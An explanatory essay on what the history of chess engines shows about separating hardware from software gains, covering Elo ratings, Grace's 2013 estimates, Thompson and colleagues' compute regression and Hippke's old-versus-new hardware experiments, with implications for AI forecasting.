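# What the history of chess engines can tell AI forecasters about algorithmic progress

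## What does it mean to divide chess progress between hardware and software?

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the positions it reaches. In 1950, Claude Shannon published a paper on how a computer might play chess. Shortly afterwards, Alan Turing wrote a chess-playing procedure that someone had to work through by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move. By 1957, Alex Bernstein had a program playing full games on an IBM 704 mainframe. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and today even an engine on a smartphone plays at championship level.

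Over those decades computers became enormously faster, and programmers learned to write much better engines. Few computing tasks have so long a record on a single scale of performance, so people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have used chess to estimate how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software. Forecasters use this question to mean at least three different things, and the answer can be large for one and small for another, even when the history is the same.

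### How an engine turns computation into strength

On its turn, an engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. This produces a branching tree of positions, and each position the engine examines is a node. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and scores the positions there. Scores are customarily measured in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as an exposed king. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best result.

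Searching deeper takes exponentially more computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simplified example in which each player always has ten moves to choose from. Looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) would then take 10,000 evaluations, and looking six plies ahead would take 1,000,000. Most engines therefore search in rounds, first to one ply, then two, then three, until their time runs out. A faster processor examines more positions in that time, so the same program finishes more rounds and finds threats that were previously too deep for it to see.

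Better software can reduce the work needed to search each extra ply (one player's move). A typical chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, and Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* how engines avoid searching all of them. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, drops a line of play as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a line already found. This reduces the effective branching factor, the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work, to about 6. Later techniques reduce it to below 2 by examining unpromising moves less deeply, at the risk of occasionally overlooking something.

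The depth gained from faster hardware depends on how much each extra ply multiplies the work. If the factor is 35, a computer 64 times faster can search barely more than one ply deeper in the same time. At a factor of 6 it gains a bit over two plies, and at a factor of 2 it gains six. Hardware and software progress therefore interact. Faster hardware adds more depth to a program that searches well, and some software improvements reach their full benefit only on a fast machine.

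Programmers can also improve the evaluation. Since 2020 Stockfish, an open-source engine and one of the strongest in the world, has used a small neural network (NNUE) to evaluate positions. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a processor benchmark built on the engine, most of the network needs only a small update after each move, so Stockfish still searches millions of nodes a second.

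Nodes per move are a convenient measure of the compute (computing work) that an engine spends, and researchers often use them, but they are difficult to compare between engines because programmers count nodes in different ways, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Nodes per Second*. Node counts can also mislead when comparing versions of the same engine. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page in the Stockfish project's documentation, a given version plays stronger when it searches more nodes per second, but a speed difference between versions with different networks has no such link to strength. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, many more than Stockfish does on an ordinary processor, but was a much weaker player.

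### What a rating measures

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It works on differences. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula predicts the stronger player's share of the points in a long series of games:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten.

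Since only rating differences enter the formula, a rating means little without the pool of opponents it was measured against. Stockfish's developers caution in their FAQ that ratings from different pools are hard to compare, and that measuring small differences between top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. This matters for long historical series such as the one by Thompson and colleagues, who used games against humans for engines up to 2006 and games between engines after that. They put Stockfish 13 at 3547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Taken literally, the formula implies that the best human in history would score about 2% of the points against it, but the gap is a rough figure because engines now hardly ever play rated games against people.

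An engine gains a certain number of rating points each time its computing power doubles, so expressing a software improvement as an amount of hardware requires a conversion rate between points and doublings. Published rates differ a good deal. In the historical data of Thompson and colleagues, ten times the compute is associated with 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team used 200 points for a tenfold speedup, or about 60 per doubling. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring what research effort yields, converts a Stockfish gain of ΔE points into a software factor of exp(ΔE/142.987), which implies about 99 points per doubling.

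A 400-point improvement that came purely from better programming is equivalent to a computer about 16 times faster at the rate in *Estimating Idea Production*, 45 times faster at Thompson and colleagues' rate, and 100 times faster at the Deep Blue team's rate. These rates come from different engines at different levels of play, so they could all be correct. But any claim that software was "worth" so many times more hardware assumes a rate for converting rating points into computer speed, and the choice of rate can change the answer by a factor of six.

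### Putting software and hardware in one unit

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what software achieves with a fixed amount of computation. A newer system can reach the old level of performance with less compute or a higher level with the same compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out for AI models. In chess, a new version of an engine can match its predecessor in a fraction of the thinking time or beat it when both have the same time.

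The compute-equivalent gain expresses the second kind of observation as a multiplier. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) developed the measure for improvements to AI models, and it applies directly to chess engines. We measure how well the old and new versions play with the same amount of compute, C, then increase the old version's compute until it plays as well as the new version did with C. If the old version needs C′ to do this, the gain is C′/C. For example, if the old engine needs five times the thinking time to catch up, the gain is 5.

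Often researchers can find only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Regan reports a contest in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. The older engine lost despite that advantage, so the gain for that pair was above 50.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from a better program as a function of compute, because an innovation may cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 on a small machine and by a factor of 30 on a large one. The paper also shows that the gain depends heavily on which program is the baseline. In its reconstruction, the same series of language models improves by about 63% a year against an old type of network and not at all against a more recent one. An estimate for chess likewise depends on the size of the machine and the choice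 of the old engine.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute is a relative quantity, which expresses how much more computation the task would have required without the improvement in algorithms.

Suppose that over eight years chess computers become 16 times faster, and better programming helps as much as a further 4-fold speedup would. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 16 × 4 = 64, which is six doublings. Hardware accounts for four of them (2⁴ = 16) and software for two (2² = 4).

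### Three questions in one

From these numbers, we can calculate software's share of the rating gain, which would be a third if every doubling of compute added the same number of points. In real engines, a doubling adds fewer points as play gets stronger. We can also calculate that the new software reduces the compute needed for the same rating by a factor of 4. Forecasters will probably want to know how fast that factor grows, which is about 19% a year, or a doubling every four years.

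"A third", "four times" and "19% a year" all describe the same eight years, but each can change independently of the others, as a few more invented histories show.

| Hardware gain | Software gain | Years | Software's share of doublings | Compute factor saved | Growth of that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16× | 4× | 8 | 2 of 6 | 4× | 19% a year |
| 1,024× | 4× | 8 | 2 of 12 | 4× | 19% a year |
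| 16× | 4× | 2 | 2 of 6 | 4× | 100% a year |
| 16× | 64× | 24 | 6 of 10 | 64× | 19% a year |

Software improved by the same amount in both rows, but its share is half as large in the second because hardware improved more. A low software share is therefore not evidence that software improved slowly.

This is why published findings about chess can look contradictory. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in engine strength since 1957, which leaves 12% for everything else, including software. The smartphone contest suggests that software improved by a factor of more than 50 in a decade, or at least 48% a year. These findings don't conflict, because the first is about shares of variation over sixty years and the second is about a factor of improvement over ten. The 12% is also an unreliable measure of software's contribution. Engines with more compute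 were mostly later engines with better programs, so comparing strength with compute alone attributes to hardware any software improvement that kept pace with it. The contest changed the program and the machine separately, which makes it better evidence of software's effect, although it was only one match between two engines.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) divides progress in AI the same way. It estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, faster than the roughly two-year doubling that Moore's law describes for chips. It nevertheless concludes that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement, because developers were also buying far more chips.

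### Why forecasters care about the split

If software gains are large, AI capabilities can grow faster than the supply of chips, because a better algorithm can run on existing machines without waiting for new chips to be made and installed. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, hardware progress improves only chips bought from then on, while software progress raises the output of the whole existing stock.

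The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5 times a year and the growth of algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2 to 6 times. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 10 to 30 times a year, with software accounting for between 30% and just over half of the doublings. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure algorithmic progress over a longer period. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They study whether AI systems that help with research could speed up this decline, which depends on the returns to research effort as well as on the past rate.

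For governments, the rate matters most. Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on such controls, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At any rate in that range, developers could soon train the systems that a fixed compute limit was meant to cover without exceeding the limit. If a single consumer graphics card became enough to train them, monitoring clusters would probably be useless.

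Not everyone finds software gains of that size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute. In its data, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 and algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5, or about twelve doublings against three. The result differs from that of *The Closing Window* partly because it concerns software's share of progress instead of its rate, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Even at 3 times a year, the bottom of the range, algorithms would pass a factor of 7.5 in under two years, while a 5,000-fold rise in compute takes more than five years at the current pace.

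## How did chess estimates enter AI forecasting?

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain by scaling up from the retina, then used chess to check the estimate. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) charted computer chess ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. On his scale, Deep Blue's specialised hardware had about 3% of a human's processing power. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with 3% efficiency, so he counted the result as support for the estimate. The support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 1% or 10% would have sounded just as plausible.

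Moravec attributed the rise in ratings to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted position scores and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. At the Deep Blue team's rate of 200 points for a tenfold speedup, those seven tenfold increases would account for roughly 1,400 of the 1,900 points, leaving about a quarter for everything else.

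Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used chess to show how much algorithmic improvements could achieve without new hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they compared Deep Blue, which ran at about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, with Deep Junior, which drew a 2003 match against Kasparov while running on a much slower computer. They concluded that chess algorithms had improved by a factor of 100 in six years, which is a doubling about every 11 months.

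One version of their passage that circulated online gives Deep Junior's speed as 0.15 trillion instructions per second, which would make the factor only 10. The correct figure is 0.015 trillion. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's slides *Panel Session Amending Moore's Law for Embedded* (2004) list Deep Junior on a server at 15 billion instructions per second, and 1.5 trillion divided by 15 billion is 100.

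The division is right, but the estimate of Deep Blue's computing power and the claim that the two machines were equally strong are both rough. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the machine's designer, describes the 480 custom chess chips that supplied most of its computing power. These chips don't run general-purpose instructions, so the 1.5 trillion figure is a conversion. Moravec put the equivalent at 1 to 3 trillion, a range that alone would allow a software factor from 67 to 200. The claim of equal strength rests on one short match for each machine, and six games can't reliably separate players 100 rating points apart. At the conversion rates in use, 100 points are worth a factor of 2 to 3 in computing power.

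### Grace's question and her method

Muehlhauser was by then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Its researchers were debating the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve themselves, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argued that the key issue was the return on reinvestment, meaning how much better an AI would become by using its own intellectual work to improve hardware and algorithms. He listed the progress of chess machines among the evidence that people had brought to the debate. MIRI's announcement *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* gives the same debate as the reason for collecting data on past algorithmic progress.

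In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) hoped to use past rates of algorithmic progress to estimate how long an intelligence explosion might take. If algorithms reliably become twice as good every half-year to five years, she reasoned, an explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, since a large jump could let one project get far ahead of its competitors. She warned against forecasting directly from the historical rate, because advanced AI systems might be more productive researchers than people and would probably attract much more investment.

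She called her report a collection of first glances at six areas where improvement is easy to measure, and chess was one of them. It is usually hard to find out how much work went into a chess program or exactly which machine it ran on. But the general pace of hardware improvement is well known, and Grace thought it often reasonable to assume that programmers used the best machines of their day. Her method was to take the overall progress and subtract the approximate contribution of hardware. For chess, this means:

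software's points per year = total points per year − (points per hardware doubling × hardware doublings per year)

The result is a residual, the improvement left after subtracting hardware's contribution. The method is practical for a long history because it doesn't require measuring software directly, but it needs good estimates of the total improvement and of how much each hardware doubling adds.

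The total improvement was the easier of the two to estimate. Grace looked at the year-end leaders on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays engines against each other on standard hardware, and found a fairly smooth rise of 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. For earlier years, she used a 1994 estimate by L. Stephen Coles of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. She also reprinted a chart that Muehlhauser had compiled in 2011, taking the ratings for ten of its machines from the same page of Moravec's book. She estimated from all this that the improvement was around 50 points a year over four decades.

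Such a steady rise can support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, used a similar chart as evidence against one. It said that ratings had risen only linearly for more than thirty years, even though computing capacity and algorithms had both improved exponentially. This is correct, but a linear rise in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning, so the conclusion depends heavily on the scale. Grace makes the general point that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure.

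### What faster hardware was worth

The oldest evidence on the value of hardware comes from BELLE, a chess machine that Ken Thompson built at Bell Labs. In the 1970s he played versions of BELLE against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra level of search added around 200 points. Above 2,000 points and seven levels, the gain from each level began to shrink. Monroe Newborn repeated the experiment with deeper searches and found a similar slowdown, but Grace found no figure for how fast the gains declined. The best programs reached 2,000 around 1980, so for the years after that she knew only that each extra level added less than 200 points.

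Grace took these results from a 1991 book by David Levy and Newborn, who estimated that an engine needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so BELLE gained about 77 points per doubling in its lower range.

Levy and Newborn also tried to confirm the 200-point figure from history. They argued that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each additional level that faster hardware made possible. Grace objected that if hardware alone explained this gain, eleven years of work on chess software had achieved roughly nothing, which she found implausible. The best programs were also rated above 2,000 for most of the period, and the BELLE matches suggest that a level is worth less in that range. More likely, hardware added fewer than 200 points per level and better software added the rest.

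To confirm that software makes a substantial difference, Grace used the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate engines on equivalent hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, had a rating of 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 had a rating of 3,102. (Grace gives the gap as 204 points, though the two ratings differ by 210.) Komodo, the highest-rated engine using the same number of processors, was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1. That is a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone over the seven years to 2013.

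This is the best evidence in Grace's chess section that software mattered, because the hardware stayed the same. But it covers only a few years, and nearly all the progress since 2006 seems to have come in a single jump, so she did not project the rate back over earlier decades. She concluded only that, since software had contributed so much recently, it would be surprising if hardware had accounted for virtually all progress in the past.

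### The jump of 2008

On the SSDF list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one leap around the end of 2008. The SSDF had just moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four times as many cores, running a 64-bit operating system. The upgrade seems to explain the leap, but at the same time a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. From the SSDF ratings alone, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the computer and how much from the program.

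Grace separated the effects of the new engine and the new hardware by comparing the SSDF list with two others, CCRL and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT). Both showed a large jump for the new Rybka at about the same time as the SSDF, although neither had changed its hardware. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points larger, which is also how much the average SSDF program gained from the new computers. She concluded that the new engine and the new hardware had each produced a large jump.

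AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* later looked for sudden advances in the SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018. The 2008 jump equaled four years of progress at the earlier pace, in an otherwise very regular record. AI Impacts likewise attributes the jump partly to hardware and partly to software, but it quotes Grace for this, so its account is not independent confirmation.

Grace also used the 120-point average gain to estimate the effect of processor speed. Comparisons of Rybka versions on CCRL suggested that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that moving to a 64-bit system adds about 30. She subtracted these effects and attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed.

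That range makes such subtractions unreliable. Quadrupling the cores is two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points on her figures. Subtracting that and another 30 points for the operating system from the average program's 120-point gain leaves between 30 and minus 30 points for the faster processor. A faster processor should not make an engine weaker, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong, or the effects don't simply add together. Grace also mentions chess-forum estimates of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. Together with 30 for the operating system, those would predict a gain of 170 points from the SSDF upgrade, 50 more than the average program gained.

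Grace also used these years to examine whether sharing ideas speeds up progress. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated engine at the time, credited much of its strength to techniques from the open-source engines Stockfish and IPPOLIT. But Grace saw decades of steady progress, the jump in 2008 and then almost no further progress up to 2013. If sharing helps as much as Houdart's account suggests, ratings might have risen faster once good open-source engines were available.

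### Why the remainder collects every error

From this evidence, Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for "approximately half of all progress" in chess. She called the estimates of hardware's importance "very noisy" and said only that they were consistent with a half. Caution is needed because the software estimate comes from subtracting hardware's contribution from total progress. If the hardware estimate is ten points a year too high, the software estimate is ten points too low, and the error can't be detected from the calculation itself.

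The table below applies the formula to a total of 50 points a year. The values for a hardware doubling come from the evidence above, and the two rates of hardware progress are common versions of Moore's law.

| Points per hardware doubling | Where the value comes from | Software's points per year if hardware doubles every two years | If hardware doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Top of Grace's range for the 2008 upgrade | 35 | 30 |
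| 60 | Chess forums; also the Deep Blue team's rate | 20 | 10 |
| 77 | BELLE, below a rating of 2,000 | 12 | −1 |

Software's share of the progress ranges from 70% to slightly below zero. The split is even if a doubling is worth 50 points at the slower hardware pace, or about 38 at the faster one. Both values are reasonable, so half is a fair central guess, but many other shares are reasonable too. The remainder attributed to software is especially unreliable when it is small. If hardware supplies 40 of the 50 points, a 25% error in the hardware figure would double software's contribution or eliminate it.

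Anyone who estimates software progress by subtracting hardware progress from chess ratings can mistake a change in the rating method for a software gain or loss. At the start of 2012, the top engines on the CEGT list all lost around 200 points at once. The programs can't have become weaker overnight, so Grace suspected a change in the rating method. Graham Banks of CCRL told her that late jumps on his list probably had a similar cause.

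Her assumption that programmers used the best hardware of their day also became less reliable over time. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the systems used for chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, as developers turned to cheaper machines. An analyst who assumes that this hardware kept improving at the full pace of Moore's law will credit too much of the progress to hardware and too little to software.

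### How "approximately half" became "a similar rate"

The economist Robin Hanson wrote about the finding before Grace published it, using a draft he had seen on a mailing list. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), he observed that algorithms seem to have improved at a "roughly comparable rate" to hardware, and "well within a factor of two". Later in the post he quoted Grace's sentence on chess, including the words "very noisy". But he opened by treating the match between the two rates as an established fact about computing in general, and he spent most of the post trying to explain it.

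Hanson's favoured explanation was that faster hardware leads to better algorithms, because programmers may have plenty of decent ideas that they can't explore until computers are fast enough. He later added that people may already know of better algorithms that have too much overhead to be useful on a small machine. He thought that self-improving software had less prospect of huge gains if algorithmic progress depends on hardware. That would also change what an even split between hardware and software means, because some of the progress that Grace's subtraction assigns to software would not have happened without faster hardware, even though hardware alone would not have produced it.

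Seven years later, two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), cited Grace in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* to argue that a model of AI progress should include both hardware and algorithms. In the heading above their discussion of her work, they state that algorithmic progress had a "similar rate to Moore's Law in some domains over decades". They are more careful in the text below, where they explain that for chess she estimated the return on a hardware doubling and attributed the rest of the Elo gain to software, that this took a good deal of judgment, and that she considered such estimates optimistic. They conclude only that progress in hardware and in algorithms "can be on a similar scale".

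Neither text uses the phrase "half and half", though readers could easily take that idea from either. Hernandez and Brown quote Grace's abstract, not her chess result. The abstract covers all six areas and puts the gains from algorithms at 50% to 100% of those from hardware, which is between a third and a half of the total. An even split is therefore the top of her general range, while for chess she considered it consistent with noisy data.

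The later wording also turns Grace's half, which is a share of rating points, into a rate. That share implies that software efficiency doubled about as often as hardware speed only if a doubling was worth the same number of points early and late in the record, or if hardware and software advanced in step throughout. The BELLE matches count against the first assumption, and the 2008 jump counts against the second.

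### Chess as evidence for compute

Other writers used the same history to argue for the importance of computing power. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), argued that in the long run, general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Chess was one of his main examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when a program relying on massive, deep search defeated Kasparov.

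Deep Blue's origins fit Sutton's account. One of Hsu's original goals for Deep Thought, its predecessor, was to see what would happen if a machine like BELLE became, say, a thousand times faster. But Sutton did not estimate what share of progress came from hardware, and we can't derive an estimate from his example. He was comparing two kinds of software, and deep search is itself an algorithm that programmers had spent decades improving. His lesson would hold even if better search methods had contributed as much as faster chips.

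Thompson and colleagues wanted to show how heavily progress in several fields depends on exponential growth in computing power, and what might be lost as Moore's law slows. They chose two board games, chess and Go, as "bellwethers". For 31 chess programs, they compared ratings with the logarithm of computing power, which they measured by the number of positions a program examines. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

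Computing power explains as much as 88% of the variation partly because it grew by a factor of about 100 million over the record, which makes most other differences look small. The programs are still typically about 180 points above or below the fitted line. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a program 180 points above the line plays as though it had five and a half times as much. A software difference of that size would matter a great deal to a forecaster, but it is easy to miss when only 12% of the variation is unexplained.

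In their data, hardware's share of the gains depends heavily on how many points a doubling of computing power is worth. On average, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. At their own rate of 73 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points, or 90%. At the Deep Blue team's 60 points, the share falls to about three-quarters. At 30 points, the top of Grace's range for the 2008 upgrade, it would be under 40%, although that value comes from much stronger engines than most in the record.

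Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation over time would not normally establish a cause. To support a causal claim, they cite experiments in each field showing that more computing power improves results, and they point out that organisations paid heavily for that power. They note that the argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending fell. Even for earlier years, such experiments show that faster machines make an engine stronger, but they do not establish that hardware contributed 88% of the historical gain.

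Positions per second is not a pure measure of hardware either. If a programmer rewrites an engine to examine positions twice as fast on the same computer, this comparison counts the software improvement as extra computing power. The paper's conclusion allows for some of this overlap by crediting half or more of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Grace's subtraction would assign many of those algorithm changes to software. Measuring the two contributions separately requires running old engines on new computers and new engines on old ones, as Michael Hippke did in experiments published in 2020 and 2021.

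## What happened when engines were run on the computing power of another era?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, attributed progress in chess engines to three factors that such an experiment would have to separate: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The last is the hardest to measure. Programmers write engines for the machines of their own day, so part of a new engine's advantage appears only on a new machine. Christiano wanted to know how much software had improved apart from this adaptation, because that matters most for predicting what would happen if the world suddenly put far more research into software.

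He proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own era, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. The saving shows how much better the new software does the old engine's job. In the second match, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. This factor includes the adaptation as well, so dividing one by the other isolates it:

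adaptation factor = factor from the second match / factor from the first match

In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Dividing 10,000 by 100 would then attribute a factor of 100 to adaptation. He warned that the first match understates software progress if programmers have stopped writing engines for small computers. The division would then overstate adaptation.

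To make the comparison fair, Christiano wanted the new engine to use no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb if producing them had taken more computation than the old programmers had available. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. A reader replied that Hippke had already done the first half.

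### A modern engine at 1994 speeds

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) imitated older computers by limiting the number of nodes that Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine without a neural network, could search in a game. He assumed that a machine ten times slower searches a tenth as many nodes in the same time. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower copies of the same engine and against older engines, which he included to calibrate the ratings. He then used old benchmarks to convert the node counts into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and matched those speeds to the years in which processors reached them.

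Stockfish 8 had a rating of roughly 3,400 at about 100,000 MIPS and 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. The 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. An ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could therefore have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

One program must slow down by a factor of about 1,500, the difference between the two speeds, to lose 550 points. This is separate from the gain from better software, which Hippke estimated by comparing Stockfish 8 with the top engines of earlier years at the same rating. He put the largest gap at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or "2-3 orders of magnitude" in compute (a factor of 100 to 1,000).

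A factor of 1,000 is hard to reconcile with ten years of hardware progress. Hippke repeated the experiment a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and listed how fast Stockfish 8 runs on processors of different ages. It searches about 6,200 nodes a second on a 1995 Pentium, 127,000 on a 1999 Pentium III and 71 million on a 2021 AMD chip. Its speed therefore increased 20-fold in the first four years and 560-fold in the next 22. At those rates, ten years of hardware progress from 1995 would make the engine a little over 100 times faster, and a factor of 1,000 would take more than 17 years.

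Hippke thought his compute figures were probably within 20% and certainly within 50%. The ratings are a larger source of error, because Kasparov's rating comes from games against people, while engines are rated mostly on games against other engines. If the two scales differ by 100 points, then at 73 points per doubling of speed, the speed needed to match Kasparov would change by a factor of 2.6, to either 26 or 176 MIPS. Desktop computers of the 1990s covered that range, so the main finding would still hold, though the date of 1994 could be wrong by a few years.

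Modern software had a smaller advantage when Hippke went back to the 386 computers of the 1980s because, he explained, no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 on modern hardware, but he strongly suspected diminishing returns on a 486. This is some evidence for the adaptation that Christiano wanted to measure, since the same new software helps less on an older machine.

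### Could the old machines really have run the new software?

Limiting nodes reproduces the speed of an old computer but not its other limits, such as memory. Hippke kept the memory constant in every test and acknowledged that this may be unrealistic for the oldest machines. The memory setting probably matters little for the 486. Hippke later noted that Stockfish's default of 128 megabytes was possible, though uncommon, on computers of that era, and that changing the setting seems to alter Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

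Memory is a more serious problem for the dedicated chess computers of the 1980s. In *The future of computer chess*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, one participant argued that real algorithmic progress should fit into 64 kilobytes of permanent storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory, and that anything larger might be hardware progress instead. Another replied that programmers in the 1980s had the same "unfair advantage" over Turing in 1948, so by this reasoning software has never progressed. A program can indeed be a genuine improvement even if it needs a larger machine. But software that doesn't fit on an old computer can't show that the old computer had unused potential, which is what Hippke was trying to measure.

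Neural networks make the problem worse. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network, and found that it lost strength faster than Stockfish 8 as the hardware slowed. Leela reached about 3,000 points at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed about half as much compute to reach the same rating. That factor of two is small beside a factor of 100, but it reflects only differences in speed. Some networks would not fit in an old machine's memory, and they run far better on graphics processors, which desktop computers did not have in 1994.

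A commenter on Christiano's proposal gave an example from Go. KataGo, an engine that uses a neural network, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search. According to the commenter, older engines can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter attributed the improvement mainly to new hardware that had made neural networks practical, since the underlying search ideas were old. Nobody could have trained such a network on the computers of twenty years earlier, so a test that runs the finished program on an old machine doesn't count the computation used to train it on a new one.

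### An old engine on modern hardware

For the second match, Christiano and Hippke wanted to use Fritz, a leading commercial program of the 1990s. Versions from before 2001 can't communicate with today's testing software, so Hippke chose Rebel 6 instead in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel was among the strongest engines from 1980 to 2005, and its author had adapted this version to the modern standard. Hippke ran it overnight against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games.

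Nobody can calculate from such a result how far apart the engines are. On a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel had a rating of 2,415, which is 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. Hippke expected a gap of that size to produce one draw in 2,199 games, but the standard Elo formula gives about one in 333, or three in 1,000. With a much faster computer, Rebel should have done better still. The very short games or the adaptor that connected it to the testing software may have hurt its results, or the formula may fail for players this far apart. Hippke could have slowed Stockfish until Rebel won some games, but that would have repeated the first match.

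He therefore compared two engines that were closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good home processor from 2013 ran Stockfish at 10 million nodes a second, and one from 2021 ran it at 78 million, so hardware had become about 8 times faster. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13.

Software contributed five of the eight doublings (2⁵ = 32) and hardware contributed three (2³ = 8). Hippke found that the eightfold hardware gain closed 189 rating points of the gap between the engines. The full gap was 379 points on CCRL, an independent list that tests many engines, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests. He concluded that compute explained 50% of progress using the CCRL figure and 30% using the Stockfish figure.

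But CCRL and the Stockfish team compare versions on equal hardware, so the gaps of 379 and 631 points measure software alone. Hippke's percentages show how much of that software gain could have come from eight years of faster hardware instead. Hardware's share of all progress is its contribution divided by the sum of that contribution and the software gap.

| Method | From hardware | From software | Hardware's share |
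|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Hippke's division, independent list | 189 points | 190 points | 50% |
| Hippke's division, self-testing | 189 points | 442 points | 30% |
| Hardware added to the software gap, independent list | 189 points | 379 points | 33% |
| Hardware added to the software gap, self-testing | 189 points | 631 points | 23% |

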